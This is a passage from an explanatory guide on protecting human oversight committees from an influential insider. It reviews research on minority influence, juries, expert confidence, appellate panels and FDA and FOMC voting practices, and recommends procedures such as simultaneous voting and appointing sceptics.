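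The facilitator must be independent of the insider. The summary should include the range of scores and the reasons for unusual answers, and members should be able to check that their own answers appear in it. Keeping the first-round answers also helps, because a narrower spread in later rounds may mean only that members have copied each other.

### Signs that members are going along

Quick agreement on a hard question is a warning sign, especially if the pre-ballots were divided. Even after a long discussion, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other, but it didn't make them agree more with other pairs. If discussion had helped them find the right answer, different pairs should have agreed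 more too.

When a member changes her mind, the chair can ask which fact or argument changed it. "The dose was lower than I thought" is a good answer. "Everyone else seems happy" suggests she is going along with the group, and the chair should ask what her original worry was and whether anyone has dealt with it.

Unasked questions are easy to miss. On the Australian boards where discussion broke down, directors withdrew, talked over each other and stopped asking the chief executive for information. A chair can check whether members have stopped asking questions by comparing the ones they wrote down beforehand with those they have asked. If the committee is ready to vote and half the questions are still unasked, the chair should read them out and have the insider answer each one.

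## When one speaker changes the majority's mind

Psychological research has found that a lone dissenter has poor odds of changing the majority's mind, though a lone expert's odds are better. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s and call it minority influence when one or a few members who disagree change the majority's views. In the film *12 Angry Men*, one juror holds out against eleven and persuades them all to acquit. If one determined speaker could regularly do this, neither an insider nor a member who wanted to stop him would need early supporters.

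### Calling blue green

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that the psychologist Serge Moscovici published with Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969. It reversed Asch's design, which had set one real participant against a majority who had been told what to answer. Groups of six looked at blue slides that differed only in brightness and said what colour they saw. Two of the six worked for the experimenters and called the slides green.

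*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that when a minority of two called every slide green, the four real participants said green in 8.42% of their answers. People who judged the slides without the pair said green 0.25% of the time. When the pair said green for only two-thirds of the slides, the figure was 1.25%, which was not reliably different from having no pair. So consistency mattered, but the result doesn't show one person changing the majority's mind, because the minority had two members and the other four still answered blue more than nine times in ten.

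In 1976, Moscovici and Lage compared the influence of minorities and majorities on the same task. Participants answered "green" 10% of the time when two accomplices consistently said it in front of four participants, compared with 40% when four accomplices all said it in front of two.

The experimenters later tested people's colour vision privately, with shades that ran from clearly blue to clearly green. Participants who had heard the consistent pair began calling the shades green earlier in that range than the control group did, but those who had faced the majority did not. Moscovici argued that people go along with a majority in public without thinking much about the slide, whereas a stubborn minority makes them wonder what it has seen. He called this private change conversion.

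### The disputed afterimages

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, used afterimages to rule out the possibility that participants had simply picked up the habit of saying "green". After staring at blue, people see a yellow-orange afterimage on a white screen. After staring at green, they see a red-purple one. If a minority changed what people saw, the afterimage should change too. The participants didn't know what colour to expect.

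Each of 46 female students sat with an accomplice of the experimenters who always called a blue slide green. The experimenters told some students that 82% of earlier participants had also seen green, and told others that only 18% had. Students in both groups rarely said green. But those who thought the accomplice belonged to a minority reported afterimages closer to red-purple than before, by about half a standard deviation, and the shift was largest after she had left the room. Students who thought she belonged to a majority showed no shift.

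Before the accomplice said anything, students in the minority condition were already slightly below the overall average, and more than a third of their shift only brought them up to it. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

Butera and colleagues describe two replications in the same issue of the journal that cast doubt on it. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift whether the accomplice represented a minority or a majority. Sorrentino, King and Leo found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later pointed out that the original "blue" slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it harder might see more green. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved in the opposite direction.

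The most likely explanation is that an odd answer made people look more carefully, no matter who gave it. A dissenter on a committee may likewise get colleagues to reopen the file, but their conclusions will then depend on what is in it.

### Private doubts and public votes

In 1994, Wood, Lundgren and colleagues pooled 97 experiments on minority influence. Butera and colleagues report that, across these experiments, minorities had more effect on what people said privately or about related issues than on what they said publicly about the disputed question. In one later experiment, students considered a minority's proposal for a new final exam. Those who had to think of both good and bad outcomes didn't become keener on the exam, but became more open to other ways of making the course harder.

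Majorities can change private opinions too, and Wood and colleagues didn't confirm the other half of Moscovici's theory, that majorities change only what people say in public.

A minority has the least influence on responses that are public, immediate and about the proposal itself, and a committee vote is usually all three. A member who argues alone against a release may lose eight to one and still leave her colleagues more doubtful about the next release. Delaying the vote might help her, since Tafani and colleagues found that a minority's effect on private views could still be present ten days later.

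In most of this work, people responded individually to a minority's opinion. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, notes that dissenters have often changed what others say openly when groups had to discuss and agree on a decision. But she concludes that minority influence is possible only in a narrow range of circumstances.

A dissenter who is willing to compromise can widen that range a little. In experiments by Gabriel Mugny, minorities that took a firm position but softened it on some points generally won more open agreement than those that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of everything. A minority that seems dogmatic can push people further away. The film's hero is right to be consistent, but a member who refuses every compromise will probably persuade fewer people.

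A minority's influence also depends on the kind of question. Mugny ran a version of Asch's line task in which he first showed some participants that lines of the same length can look different. The minority then had no influence on these participants, public or private, presumably because they assumed the minority had fallen for the illusion. A lone member who disputes a technical fact has the same problem unless colleagues have reason to think she knows better.

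### Outnumbered jurors

Juries are a tougher test because jurors argue for hours about something that matters. In the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 American trials and worked out how each jury had first voted. The first majority got its verdict more than 90% of the time. Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 jury studies in *Jury Decision Making* (2001) and found about the same figure.

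They also combined the studies that recorded both jurors' initial preferences and the outcome. Most of these used mock juries. The six-person juries are closest in size to an oversight committee, and Devine and colleagues' counts give the following results for them:

| Initial split | Juries | Majority got its verdict | Minority got its verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 357 | 314 (88%) | 6 (2%) | 37 (10%) |
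| 4 to 2 | 709 | 437 (62%) | 84 (12%) | 188 (27%) |

In twelve-person juries, none of the 37 lone dissenters got the verdict they wanted, though three prevented a verdict. One juror can often do this because many juries must be unanimous, but a committee that decides by majority would outvote a lone dissenter.

Two dissenting jurors won seven times as often as one, and they prevented a verdict in another quarter of cases. Pairs who favoured acquittal won 20% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs who favoured conviction. The standard of proof probably explains much of this gap, because a juror who wants an acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt. By the same logic, if a committee puts the burden of proof on the proposal, an insider who wants it rejected has an easier job than one who wants it approved.

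This advantage may be smaller in real trials. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed 367 felony trials using questionnaires that jurors filled in afterwards. Large initial majorities got their verdict 89% of the time when they favoured conviction and 87% when they favoured acquittal.

Jurors also reported on the questionnaires what verdict they would have given alone. Depending on how one counts verdicts in trials with several charges, between 38% and 54% of juries included someone who would have decided differently from the jury. Of 351 dissenters, 269 went along with the others and 82 held out until the jury deadlocked. Dissenters said they took more part in the discussion than other jurors but felt less influential.

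### How some minorities win

Discussion matters more than the 90% figure suggests. Some juries talk at length before their first ballot, so a persuasive juror may already have changed several minds by then. And in one trial in ten, the verdict still differs from the one the first majority wanted.

Experiments that Devine and colleagues review give some idea of how this happens. Kameda and Sugimori formed six-person mock juries that were split four to two over a death sentence. Some met as a full group from the start, and most of these chose death. Others first met in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they were briefly the majority. None of these juries chose death, and most couldn't agree on a verdict. A committee could help dissenters by letting small groups discuss a proposal before the full meeting, although an insider who picks the groups could use the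 same method to sway the committee.

Stasser and colleagues had two jurors in a four-person majority argue for the side they opposed. Jurors then changed their minds according to how many arguments they had heard for each side, and the initial split mattered less. This should worry a committee whose insider knows the file best, because the insider can produce more arguments than anyone else.

Norbert Kerr tracked when jurors changed their minds. The first change predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did, and juries rarely reversed direction once opinion had started to shift. If the first committee member to switch sides with the insider, the chair should slow the discussion down.

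### What an insider has that a dissenter lacks

Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) explain in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* that researchers often define a minority as having no special competence or status, to distinguish its members from experts and political leaders. The weak results for lone dissenters therefore don't apply directly to the medical director who ran the trial.

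Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, proposed that the influence of a majority or a minority is the product of its members' strength (which includes their power or status), their closeness to the target, and their number. Each additional person adds less influence than the one before.

If influence grows with the square root of the number of people, four ordinary members have only twice the influence of one, so an insider whom colleagues find twice as credible can match all four. The insider would have to be four times as credible if influence grew in direct proportion to numbers. Bond's review, described in the last section, found that curves like the square root usually fit conformity data no better than a straight line, so the square root may overstate the insider's influence.

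Expertise doesn't automatically persuade either. Devine and colleagues found that jurors examine expert witnesses as critically as any other witness, and often regard professional experts as hired guns. Experts have more influence when they tie their general knowledge to the facts of the case. Insiders do this naturally because the case under review is their own project.

### The confident, the talkative and the accurate

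Following the most confident speaker would do a committee little harm if that person were usually right, and within limits it is a sensible rule. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) asked pairs of students to identify a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a computer-made likeness that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had one that resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but couldn't show each other the likenesses, and they earned money for agreeing on the right face.

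The better-informed students were more confident, which helped them persuade their partners. The effect was larger with geometric shapes than with faces. It was similar whether people talked in person or typed messages, so it seems to depend more on what people say than on their tone of voice. The better-informed student also usually suggested an answer first, which may itself have been persuasive.

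But these pairs wanted the same result. Pulford and colleagues point out that a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years won't persuade many customers, because they know he wants to sell it. An insider also has a stake, though it is easier to forget when he is a respected colleague.

Even sincere confidence can mislead. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, found that people are most confident in the answers that most others would also give, whether or not those answers are correct. When most people had the right answer, taking the answer of the more confident of two people worked better than relying on the more accurate one, but it worked worse when most people were wrong. Confidence is therefore most likely to mislead a committee when the obvious answer is false, which is also when the committee most needs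 the member who has doubts.

*Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* reports an experiment in which people gave private answers and then reached a consensus. An answer was more likely to become the group's if it was correct, and also if the person who gave it was confident. Confidence made less difference in larger groups, especially when the answer was wrong. Very small panels may therefore be the most exposed to a member who is confident but wrong.

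Talking time is a worse guide to expertise than confidence is. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on collective decisions, warns that people may mistake someone who can talk at length for an expert, although the most talkative people aren't always right. In Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, the psychologist Cameron Anderson describes a study in which the most dominant quarter of people offered answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two groups were equally competent.

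Jury forepersons do 25% to 35% of the talking, when an equal share on a jury of twelve would be about 8%. Devine and colleagues found signs that forepersons have extra influence over how much money a jury awards, but no study showed that they had more influence than other jurors over who was liable. A talkative insider may similarly find it easier to change an oversight committee's mind about a number, such as the size of a trial, than about a yes-or-no decision.

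Groups can also give real experts too little weight. In experiments in Denmark, Iran and China, pairs gave almost equal weight to both partners' opinions even when one was clearly better at the task. They kept doing so after the researchers told them about the gap or paid them for accuracy. So a committee can't rely on discussion alone to find out who knows most.

A committee can better judge a persuasive insider by checking his past predictions. Pulford and colleagues cite research in which people assumed that confident speakers were accurate but revised that view once they learned how often the speakers had been wrong. If an insider was 90% sure that each of his last ten projects would finish on time and only four did, members should hear this before he tells them how sure he is about the next one.

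### One judge out of three

Laboratory groups usually break up within an hour. The best field evidence on one member's influence comes from the US federal courts of appeals, where three judges hear a case and two votes decide it. The courts assign judges to panels roughly at random, so researchers can compare how the same kinds of judges vote when they sit with different colleagues.

In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Ellman studied how judges' votes varied with the politics of their colleagues on a panel. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough guide to the judge's politics. In areas such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation, judges voted more strongly along party lines when both colleagues came from their own side, and less strongly when both came from the other. In abortion and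 death penalty cases, judges' own party still mattered but their colleagues' party made little difference, probably because judges held firm convictions on these subjects.

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin compared the decisions of male and female judges in 13 areas of law. They found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to decide in favour of the person alleging discrimination. Having a woman on the panel made men 12 to 14 points more likely to decide that way.

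John Kastellec found an even stronger effect in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013). Black judges were more likely than nonblack judges to uphold affirmative action programmes, and adding one black judge to a panel with two nonblack judges almost guaranteed that it would uphold the programme.

These effects are much larger than the experiments with blue slides would suggest, and researchers disagree about why. The lone judge may know something her colleagues don't, such as how workplace discrimination tends to happen, and persuade them with it. If so, her colleagues are better informed rather than swayed.

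Alternatively, judges may compromise to avoid a dissent, which takes time to write and answer and can strain relations between people who will work together for decades. Joshua Fischman reanalysed many of these studies and argued that colleagues' votes explain the pattern better than their party, sex or race. He found much the same effect in different kinds of cases, which fits a general habit of seeking consensus. On this account, the lone judge often gives way to the majority too.

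A third explanation is that a lone member can alert outsiders. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied cases in which legal doctrine required judges to accept a government agency's decision that they were likely to dislike for political reasons. Panels with one judge from the other party followed the doctrine much more often than panels with three judges from the same party. Cross and Tiller suggested that the lone judge acts as a potential whistleblower, because her dissent could draw a higher court's attention. In later work, Kastellec found that a lone judge had more influence when the Supreme Court was likely to agree with her.

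Most oversight committees have no higher court above them, so a dissenter on one has less leverage. A committee can give her more by sending every written dissent to a body that can reopen the decision. The same evidence is also a reason not to give the insider a seat. Two colleagues who prefer to agree may compromise with him, giving him more influence than the single vote counted in the first section's arithmetic.

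### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A dissenter can be useful without winning the vote. One accurate ally made it much easier for Asch's participants to resist the majority, and even a mistaken dissenter can help. Butera and colleagues describe an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler in which groups of six had to find a simple figure hidden inside more complex ones. When two members insisted on an answer, the remaining members found more correct solutions that nobody had mentioned than when four members insisted. This was true whether the pair's answer was right or wrong.

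Since real dissenters are scarce, some committees assign a member to argue against the proposal as a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested the practice in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared an apparently sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned view, one known to hold the opposite view, and one whose own view nobody knew. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

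This is probably because nobody can change a devil's advocate's mind, and nobody has to wonder why she holds her view. Members can listen politely, give their standard answers and feel that they have heard the other side. An insider may welcome a devil's advocate for this reason, especially if he can suggest who plays the part.

Assigned critics still have some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups and individuals made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. A committee whose members all favour a proposal should therefore appoint a critic if it can't find a real one. She will do the job better if she has time and access to the data, because she may then find an objection she believes.

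### Choosing members

The jury figures are a reason to appoint at least two members who are likely to doubt the kind of proposal the committee will see. A lone sceptic in a group of six almost never prevails, and her colleagues can attribute her objections to temperament. Two sceptics can check each other's reasoning and are harder to dismiss. Both should also meet the other members before the first difficult decision, since directors with few ties to their colleagues are especially likely to keep doubts to themselves.

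At least one sceptic needs technical knowledge close to the insider's. Without it, she is like the minority in Mugny's illusion experiment, whom everyone assumed to be wrong. She doesn't need to know the insider's project as well as he does, but she should know the field well enough to tell whether he has answered her question.

Varied backgrounds help when they bear on the decision. Sex made a consistent difference in only one of the 13 areas of law that Boyd, Epstein and Martin examined, and Waters and Hans found that jurors' sex, race, education and age were poor predictors of who would dissent. Whoever appoints members can learn more by giving candidates an old proposal and asking what would worry them about it. If five candidates all name the same risk, the committee probably also needs someone who names a different one.

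The insider should have no part in these appointments. If he did, his best choice would be a sceptic he expects to convince rather than an obvious friend, because support from a colleague with a reputation for caution is worth more to him, as explained in the section on private lobbying.

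## Taking the vote

A sceptic who keeps her doubts throughout the discussion may still drop them during the vote if she hears six colleagues approve the proposal before her turn. Many committees use sequential voting, in which members vote one at a time, going around the table or down a list of names. In simultaneous voting, all members commit to a vote before seeing anyone else's.

### What an early vote is worth

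Members who vote later learn what earlier voters think, and using that information is often sensible. Suppose five members, each right 70% of the time, vote in turn. Each weighs her own judgment together with the earlier votes, chooses the answer more likely to be right, and follows her own judgment if the two sides balance. If the first two approve, the third also approves, even if she thinks the proposal is bad, because two opinions outweigh one. The fourth and fifth members do the same. A herd vote is a vote that goes against the voter's own assessment because of the votes she has already seen.

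Herding lowers this committee's accuracy only slightly, from 83.7% when everyone votes at once to 81.9%. But it raises the chance of a unanimous vote from 17% to 58%, and a unanimous result may reflect the judgment of only two people.

The harm is greater when one of the five members is an insider who always approves, and the others think he is an ordinary member. When members vote in turn, the committee stops a bad proposal 70% of the time if he votes last, but only 55% if he votes first. When they vote simultaneously, it stops one 65% of the time. If he votes first and an ally votes second, the committee never stops a bad proposal, whereas it would still stop about a third of them with simultaneous voting.

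Real committee members talk to each other before they vote, and some hold firm views that two early votes won't change. The best evidence on how often members follow each other's votes comes from the FDA, which changed its voting method in the summer of 2007.

### The FDA stops voting in turn

Before the change, the chair of an FDA panel picked a member to vote first. That member stated their name, their vote and sometimes a reason, and then the next member did the same. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a panel member at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx who admitted hoping not to go first on such a difficult question.

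The FDA worried that early votes could influence later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience, so it told panels to vote simultaneously. At first they often voted by raising hands, and later by pressing buttons. Afterward, each member states their vote for the record and explains it.

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from FDA panel meetings between 1996 and 2014. Panels that voted in turn were unanimous on 48% of questions, and panels that voted simultaneously were unanimous on 29%. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in *Management Science*, found that the FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. Some of that gap must exist because unanimous panels had easier cases, but an insider who has won a majority still has reason to want the last few votes.

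### Telling herd votes from honest agreement

Committee members can agree without herding, because a good drug should win most of the votes under any voting method. Newham and Midjord's model therefore allows for honest reasons to agree. The shared evidence may favour one answer, and members who judge accurately will often reach the same conclusion independently. Members may also differ in how much proof they demand. These factors affect simultaneous votes too, so those votes show how much agreement to expect when members can't follow one another.

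The order of the sequential votes provides another clue. If members ignore each other, two "no" votes out of ten are as likely to come at the start as at the end. If some members follow earlier votes, an early run of approvals will make further approvals more common than the drug's merits can explain. The model uses these patterns to estimate the share of members who take earlier votes into account.

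About half of members were willing to follow earlier voters, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes. This is because a member who is willing to follow usually agrees with the earlier voters anyway or is too sure of her own view to be swayed by them. On a panel of eleven, 9% is about one vote per question. When Newham and Midjord simulated panels with and without herding, this much herding raised the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 16 percentage points, which is most of the difference in the real data.

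Temporary members were more willing than regular members to follow earlier votes (55% compared with 38%). This is unfortunate because the FDA often invites temporary members for their knowledge of a particular disease or treatment, and they may not use that knowledge if they follow others. Patient representatives were the least willing, at 32%, though that estimate is imprecise.

Transcripts occasionally show a member openly deferring to what others have said. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a 2003 meeting about the safety of a lung drug. One member thought the question as written called for a "no", but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far".

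### A different explanation: better discussions

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another reason for the drop in unanimous votes. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes can stay quiet during the discussion and still find out what they think. If everyone votes at once, she has to ask them beforehand.

The researchers tested this with transcripts of 563 meetings held from 1999 through 2016. They measured how broad each discussion was by using software that places words with similar meanings close together and calculating how far the meeting's words spread out. After the change, discussions became broader, members' speaking time became more equal, and the share of questions that named another panel member rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

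The chance of a unanimous vote fell from 44.5% to 32.1%, after adjusting for product type, panel make-up and other differences. Wider discussion explained 52.5% of this fall. The rest, which would include any effect of herding, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

That doesn't rule out herding. The estimate of the remaining effect is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or as large as the entire fall. The researchers also couldn't choose which panels had wide discussions, and a complicated drug may both widen the discussion and split the vote.

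Newham and Midjord's estimate has the opposite weakness, because their model leaves out discussion. If panels heard more varied arguments after 2007 and disagreed more as a result, some of that disagreement could appear in the estimate as an end to herding. But wider discussion can't easily explain patterns in the order of sequential votes, since most of the discussion is over before the first member votes. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the existing data can't show how much each one explains.

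A committee can prevent herding just by hiding the votes until everyone has voted, but to improve the discussion as well, it has to tell members before they start talking that they won't see each other's votes. The chair should therefore announce the method at the start of the meeting.

### Whether the decisions got better

Fewer unanimous votes are an improvement only if the decisions are at least as good. The Management Science researchers followed 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. Of the drugs judged by sequential vote, 8.6% (6 of 70) later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 3.4% (5 of 145) of those judged by simultaneous vote. Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

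This is weak evidence because there were only 11 withdrawals. If the voting method made no difference, six or more of the 11 would still fall among the first 70 drugs about one time in ten. The later drugs had also been on sale for less time, and when the researchers took that into account, the difference in withdrawals was not statistically significant.

The evidence from boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label, is stronger. Among drugs that went on sale without one, 33% of the earlier group (14 of 43) eventually received one, compared with 9% of the later group (6 of 68). This difference remained significant after the adjustment for time on the market.

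A more basic problem with both comparisons is that every panel changed its method at the same time, leaving no group that kept voting in turn. Anything else that changed around 2007 could therefore explain the results. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and critics had accused the FDA of being too friendly to drug companies. The rules on members' financial ties to those companies were also getting stricter. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found only a weak link between such ties, as the FDA defines them, and votes for approval. But they also found that a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts sharply reduced the panels' average expertise and led to more votes for approval.

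The Management Science researchers adjusted for conflicts of interest and found similar effects on discussion and unanimity when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. This makes slow trends a less likely explanation, but it can't exclude another change at about the same time. There is still a good case for simultaneous voting, because it takes almost no effort and neither explanation is a reason to prefer voting in turn.

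When members vote by raising their hands, they can see how others are voting before they commit themselves. When a committee votes on several related questions, the first result shows how colleagues are likely to vote on the next. A committee can avoid both problems by collecting written or electronic answers to all the related questions before it shows any of them.

### Votes with conditions attached

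Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA made a second change in 2007 that mattered at least as much as the first. Members used to vote aloud, so they could add to their answers. Now they must choose "yes", "no" or "abstain" before explaining their vote.

In February 2005, a panel voted 17 to 15 that Merck could put Vioxx back on the market. Four of the 17 added conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children, so they were approving something different from what the FDA had asked about. Without them, the vote would have been 13 in favour and 15 against. The FDA did not act on the recommendation.

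At a 2006 meeting on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis, one member asked whether he could vote yes for short-term use and no for long-term use. The chair insisted on a plain answer, and the member voted no. Four other members said, in effect, yes but only for the short term, and the chair counted all four as yes votes.

After the change, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, which suggests that some members had been using conditional answers to avoid a choice. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36% in Urfalino and Costa's small sample (38 votes before the change and 83 after). The share of votes with a majority of at least three-quarters, including unanimous votes, stayed at about 70%. Urfalino and Costa take this as a sign that experts mostly agree because the evidence points one way, while a few undecided members go along with the rest.

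If the chair counts "yes, if" as "yes", the insider gets the approval and may later argue about the condition. When several members want the same condition, the chair should write it into a new motion for the committee to vote on. Members who would approve only the conditional version can then safely reject the original.

### Who speaks first

Even when committee members vote simultaneously, they still speak one at a time beforehand. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. The seating plan determined when members spoke, and those who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

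One possible reason is that early speakers decide what the discussion is about, so later speakers raise their concerns after most colleagues have made up their minds. The result seems to conflict with herding, since late voters who follow the others should end up in the majority. But Broniatowski and Magee left out unanimous votes, where successful herding would show up.

Newham and Midjord's study of drug panels can't prove that speaking late caused anyone to lose, because the chair and the committee's executive secretary drew up the seating plan together instead of assigning seats at random. Seats showed no relation to members' background, however. A committee can easily take control of the speaking order away from the chair by drawing lots before each item.

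### How many votes approval should need

An insider with one seat and one ally needs only one more vote to win a simple majority on a committee of five. If approval takes four votes, he needs two more. With the same members, each right 70% of the time, a four-vote rule gives these results:

| Votes the insider controls | Chance of stopping a bad proposal | Chance of approving a good one |
|---|---|---|
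| 0 | 0.969 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.910 |

If a proposal needs four of the five votes to pass, a committee with two captured votes stops a bad proposal with probability 0.784, compared with 0.343 under a simple majority. The insider controls two of the four votes he needs, so the three honest members decide by majority, as they would if they were the whole committee.

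The drawback of this protection is that an honest committee approves only 53% of good proposals (see the first section). If half of all proposals are good, and rejecting a good one is as harmful as approving a bad one, an honest committee makes the right decision 75% of the time under the four-vote rule and 84% under a simple majority. With one captured vote, both rules give the right decision 78% of the time. The four-vote rule is better only when the insider controls at least two votes.

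The choice of voting rule also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Even without an insider, the four-vote rule is better if approving a bad proposal does more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That may well be true for a panel reviewing a drug with possibly fatal side effects, but probably not for one reviewing a minor software update.

A higher threshold also helps against an insider who has no vote but slants the briefing. In the first section's example of a slanted briefing, a four-vote rule would stop a bad proposal 66% of the time, about twice as often as a simple majority. No voting rule helps if the briefing convinces every member of the same false claim.

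The four-vote rule has the opposite effect when the insider wants a rejection. He can block any proposal with two votes, and with only his own he lowers a good proposal's chance of passing from 53% to 24%. A committee should therefore ask which result its insiders usually want before it raises the threshold. It should also set the threshold before it knows what the next proposal is, so that nobody can choose the rule to suit the case.

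### Requiring everyone to agree

In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that unanimity, which looks like the safest voting rule, may not be safe, because members have a reason not to vote for what they believe. If all five members had to approve and each voted for what she believed, a bad proposal would pass only 0.2% of the time, although a good one would pass just 17% of the time.

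Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result only if everyone else approves. A member with doubts can therefore reason that if her vote matters, her four colleagues have judged the proposal to be good and are probably right, so she should approve too. But if her colleagues reason in the same way, their approvals no longer reliably show what they think, and she can't rely on them as much. In the model's equilibrium, doubtful members approve some of the time.

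For the same five members, if half of all proposals are good and both mistakes are equally harmful, this reasoning leads to the following results:

| Votes needed | Doubtful members who approve anyway | Chance of stopping a bad proposal | Chance of approving a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.888 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.822 | 0.512 |

Unanimity now lets through more bad proposals than a simple majority does and approves far fewer good ones. The four-vote rule still stops more bad proposals than a simple majority, but by a smaller margin than when members vote for what they believe.

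Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, published in 2000. Participants in groups of three or six each received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, those whose clue pointed to innocence still voted to convict more than a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six. Individuals therefore behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. In groups of six, participants whose clue pointed to innocence voted to convict less often than the theory requires, so enough of them voted to acquit that the unanimity rule still protected innocent defendants.

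These results come from votes without open discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested what happens when participants can exchange messages before voting. Simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity led to clearly different decisions when participants couldn't communicate. Exchanging messages reduced those differences and improved decisions under all three rules. People mostly told each other the truth about their clues, even when they wanted different results. Once they had pooled the clues, they usually agreed on the answer, so the number of votes required made less difference.

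An oversight committee can't count on the same benefit, because in these experiments each person held one small clue and nobody controlled most of the evidence. If an insider controls most of it, members may pool everything they know and still agree on the wrong answer.

Unanimity also gives one stubborn or captured member a veto. A committee can protect a lone sceptic with less risk by letting her keep the discussion open while still deciding by majority. FDA panels already seem to work this way. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, studied 803 questions that the panels voted on between 2007 and 2020, and estimated that on 14 of the 15 committees, discussion ended only when every member was ready.

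Canen and Iaryczower then used their model to predict the effects of other rules. Letting a simple or two-thirds majority end the discussion made little difference, though it usually lowered accuracy slightly. Almost eliminating the questions and answers reduced the chance of a correct recommendation much more, by over ten percentage points on eight of the committees. These are predictions from a model, not comparisons of the recommendations with how the drugs later performed. But they suggest that a chair who calls an early vote to save time may do more harm than a sceptic who keeps asking questions.

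## Keeping records and checking whether the committee was swayed

A five-to-none vote looks the same in the minutes whether all five members were convinced from the start or three gave in during the last half hour. Telling the difference requires a record of what members thought before they voted. Few committees keep one, and fewer let outsiders read it. The best-studied exception is the committee that sets US interest rates.

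### More disagreement than the votes show

At full strength, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) consists of the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how the records of its meetings became public. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nothing from the tapes was kept. In October 1993, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later agreed to publish new ones after a five-year delay.

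Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare what members said about the proposals of the chair, Alan Greenspan, with how they voted:

| | Share disagreeing with Greenspan |
|---|---|
| Voting members, speaking about the interest rate | 11.8% |
| Non-voting members, speaking about the interest rate | 19.3% |
| Voting members, speaking about the likely direction of the next change | 19.1% |
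| Official votes, which covered both questions | 7.5% |

These are Meade's corrected figures. The abstract of *The FOMC* still puts disagreement about the interest rate at around 30%, which was too high.

Some members therefore argued against a proposal and then voted for it, but this doesn't show that Greenspan swayed them. Meade suggests that a member may not think a small disagreement is worth a formal dissent, or may want to support a chair who has to defend the decision before Congress. A member may also speak up to influence the next meeting rather than the current one. The gap was much larger on the US Supreme Court of the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of their private votes and 9% of their published ones, according to research that Meade cites.

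A run of unanimous votes is poor evidence that nobody had doubts. Lacker (2024) notes that there were few formal dissents on the FOMC in 2021 and 2022, even though economists outside the Federal Reserve held widely differing views.

### Measuring the chair's weight

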